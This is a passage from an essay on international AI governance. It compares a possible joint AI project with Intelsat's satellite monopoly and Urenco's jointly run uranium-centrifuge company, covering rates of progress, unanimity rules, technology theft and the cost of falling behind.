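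None of this did much damage, which is where the comparison with AI fails. When PanAmSat launched a rival satellite, Intelsat's members lost some revenue, but PanAmSat gained no power over them. Armed forces had their own satellites all along, so the monopoly never covered the most sensitive uses. An AI monopoly that ended the same way might leave one state with superior AI, which is what the members had joined to prevent.

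AI also improves faster than satellites did. At Intelsat's rate of improvement, a three-month delay meant giving up a little over 6% of a satellite's capacity. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, three months of progress lets outsiders reach the same AI capability with 36% less computation. Delay was also less risky for Intelsat because the Europeans needed years to build anything comparable, while China already trains models only months behind the frontier. But one difference favours a joint AI project. As Forethought points out, the United States depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites, so it has more reason to keep them as partners.

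### Urenco's centrifuges

Urenco is an example of joint development without a monopoly. The company enriches uranium, mostly for power station fuel, by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in tall cylinders called centrifuges. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop the technology together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and must decide unanimously on sensitive matters, such as exports of the technology, while managers make the ordinary business decisions.

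Three medium-sized states jointly control Urenco, yet its centrifuges beat gaseous diffusion, the older method that the larger nuclear programmes of the United States and France used for decades. The partners began with separate national designs and tested them in different pilot plants before they settled on common machines, which they have since replaced with several better generations. Their process needs about a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion does. France bought half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business in 2006 and switched to its machines. The last American diffusion plant closed in 2013, three years after Urenco started production in New Mexico.

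Urenco did this while competing for customers. It has roughly 30% of the world's enrichment capacity, and Russia, which had industrial centrifuges before Urenco existed, has more than 40%. Urenco therefore always had a strong reason to cut costs, which a monopoly would lack. We can't infer from its history how fast the same three governments would have moved without rivals. But the history suggests that a unanimity rule need not stop technical progress if governments apply it to a short list of decisions and leave the rest to managers.

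Agreement on the items on that short list could be slow. In the 1970s the partners argued over enriched uranium for Brazil, because Dutch politicians wanted stricter safeguards than the British and German governments had accepted. The dispute delayed the contract and encouraged West Germany to build its own enrichment plant at Gronau, which opened in 1985. If a member of an AI monopoly lost patience in the same way, it could not develop a model on its own without leaving the agreement.

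The partners also lost secrets. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. A similar theft from a joint AI developer could end its lead much faster than losing three months a year to approvals would. Urenco later became more careful with both its staff and its partners. It supplies centrifuges to the French and American plants as sealed "black boxes", so operators can use the machines without learning how to make them.

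The comparison between Urenco and AI is weakest on the consequences of falling behind. A centrifuge plant runs for decades, and a country with outdated machines pays somewhat more for fuel or buys it from someone else. Urenco's owners could wait for unanimity because Russia or any other rival could not have dominated them with a better centrifuge. Urenco is therefore a closer model for a middle-power laboratory that wants a reliable supply of good AI than for a monopoly that has to stay ahead of everyone else.
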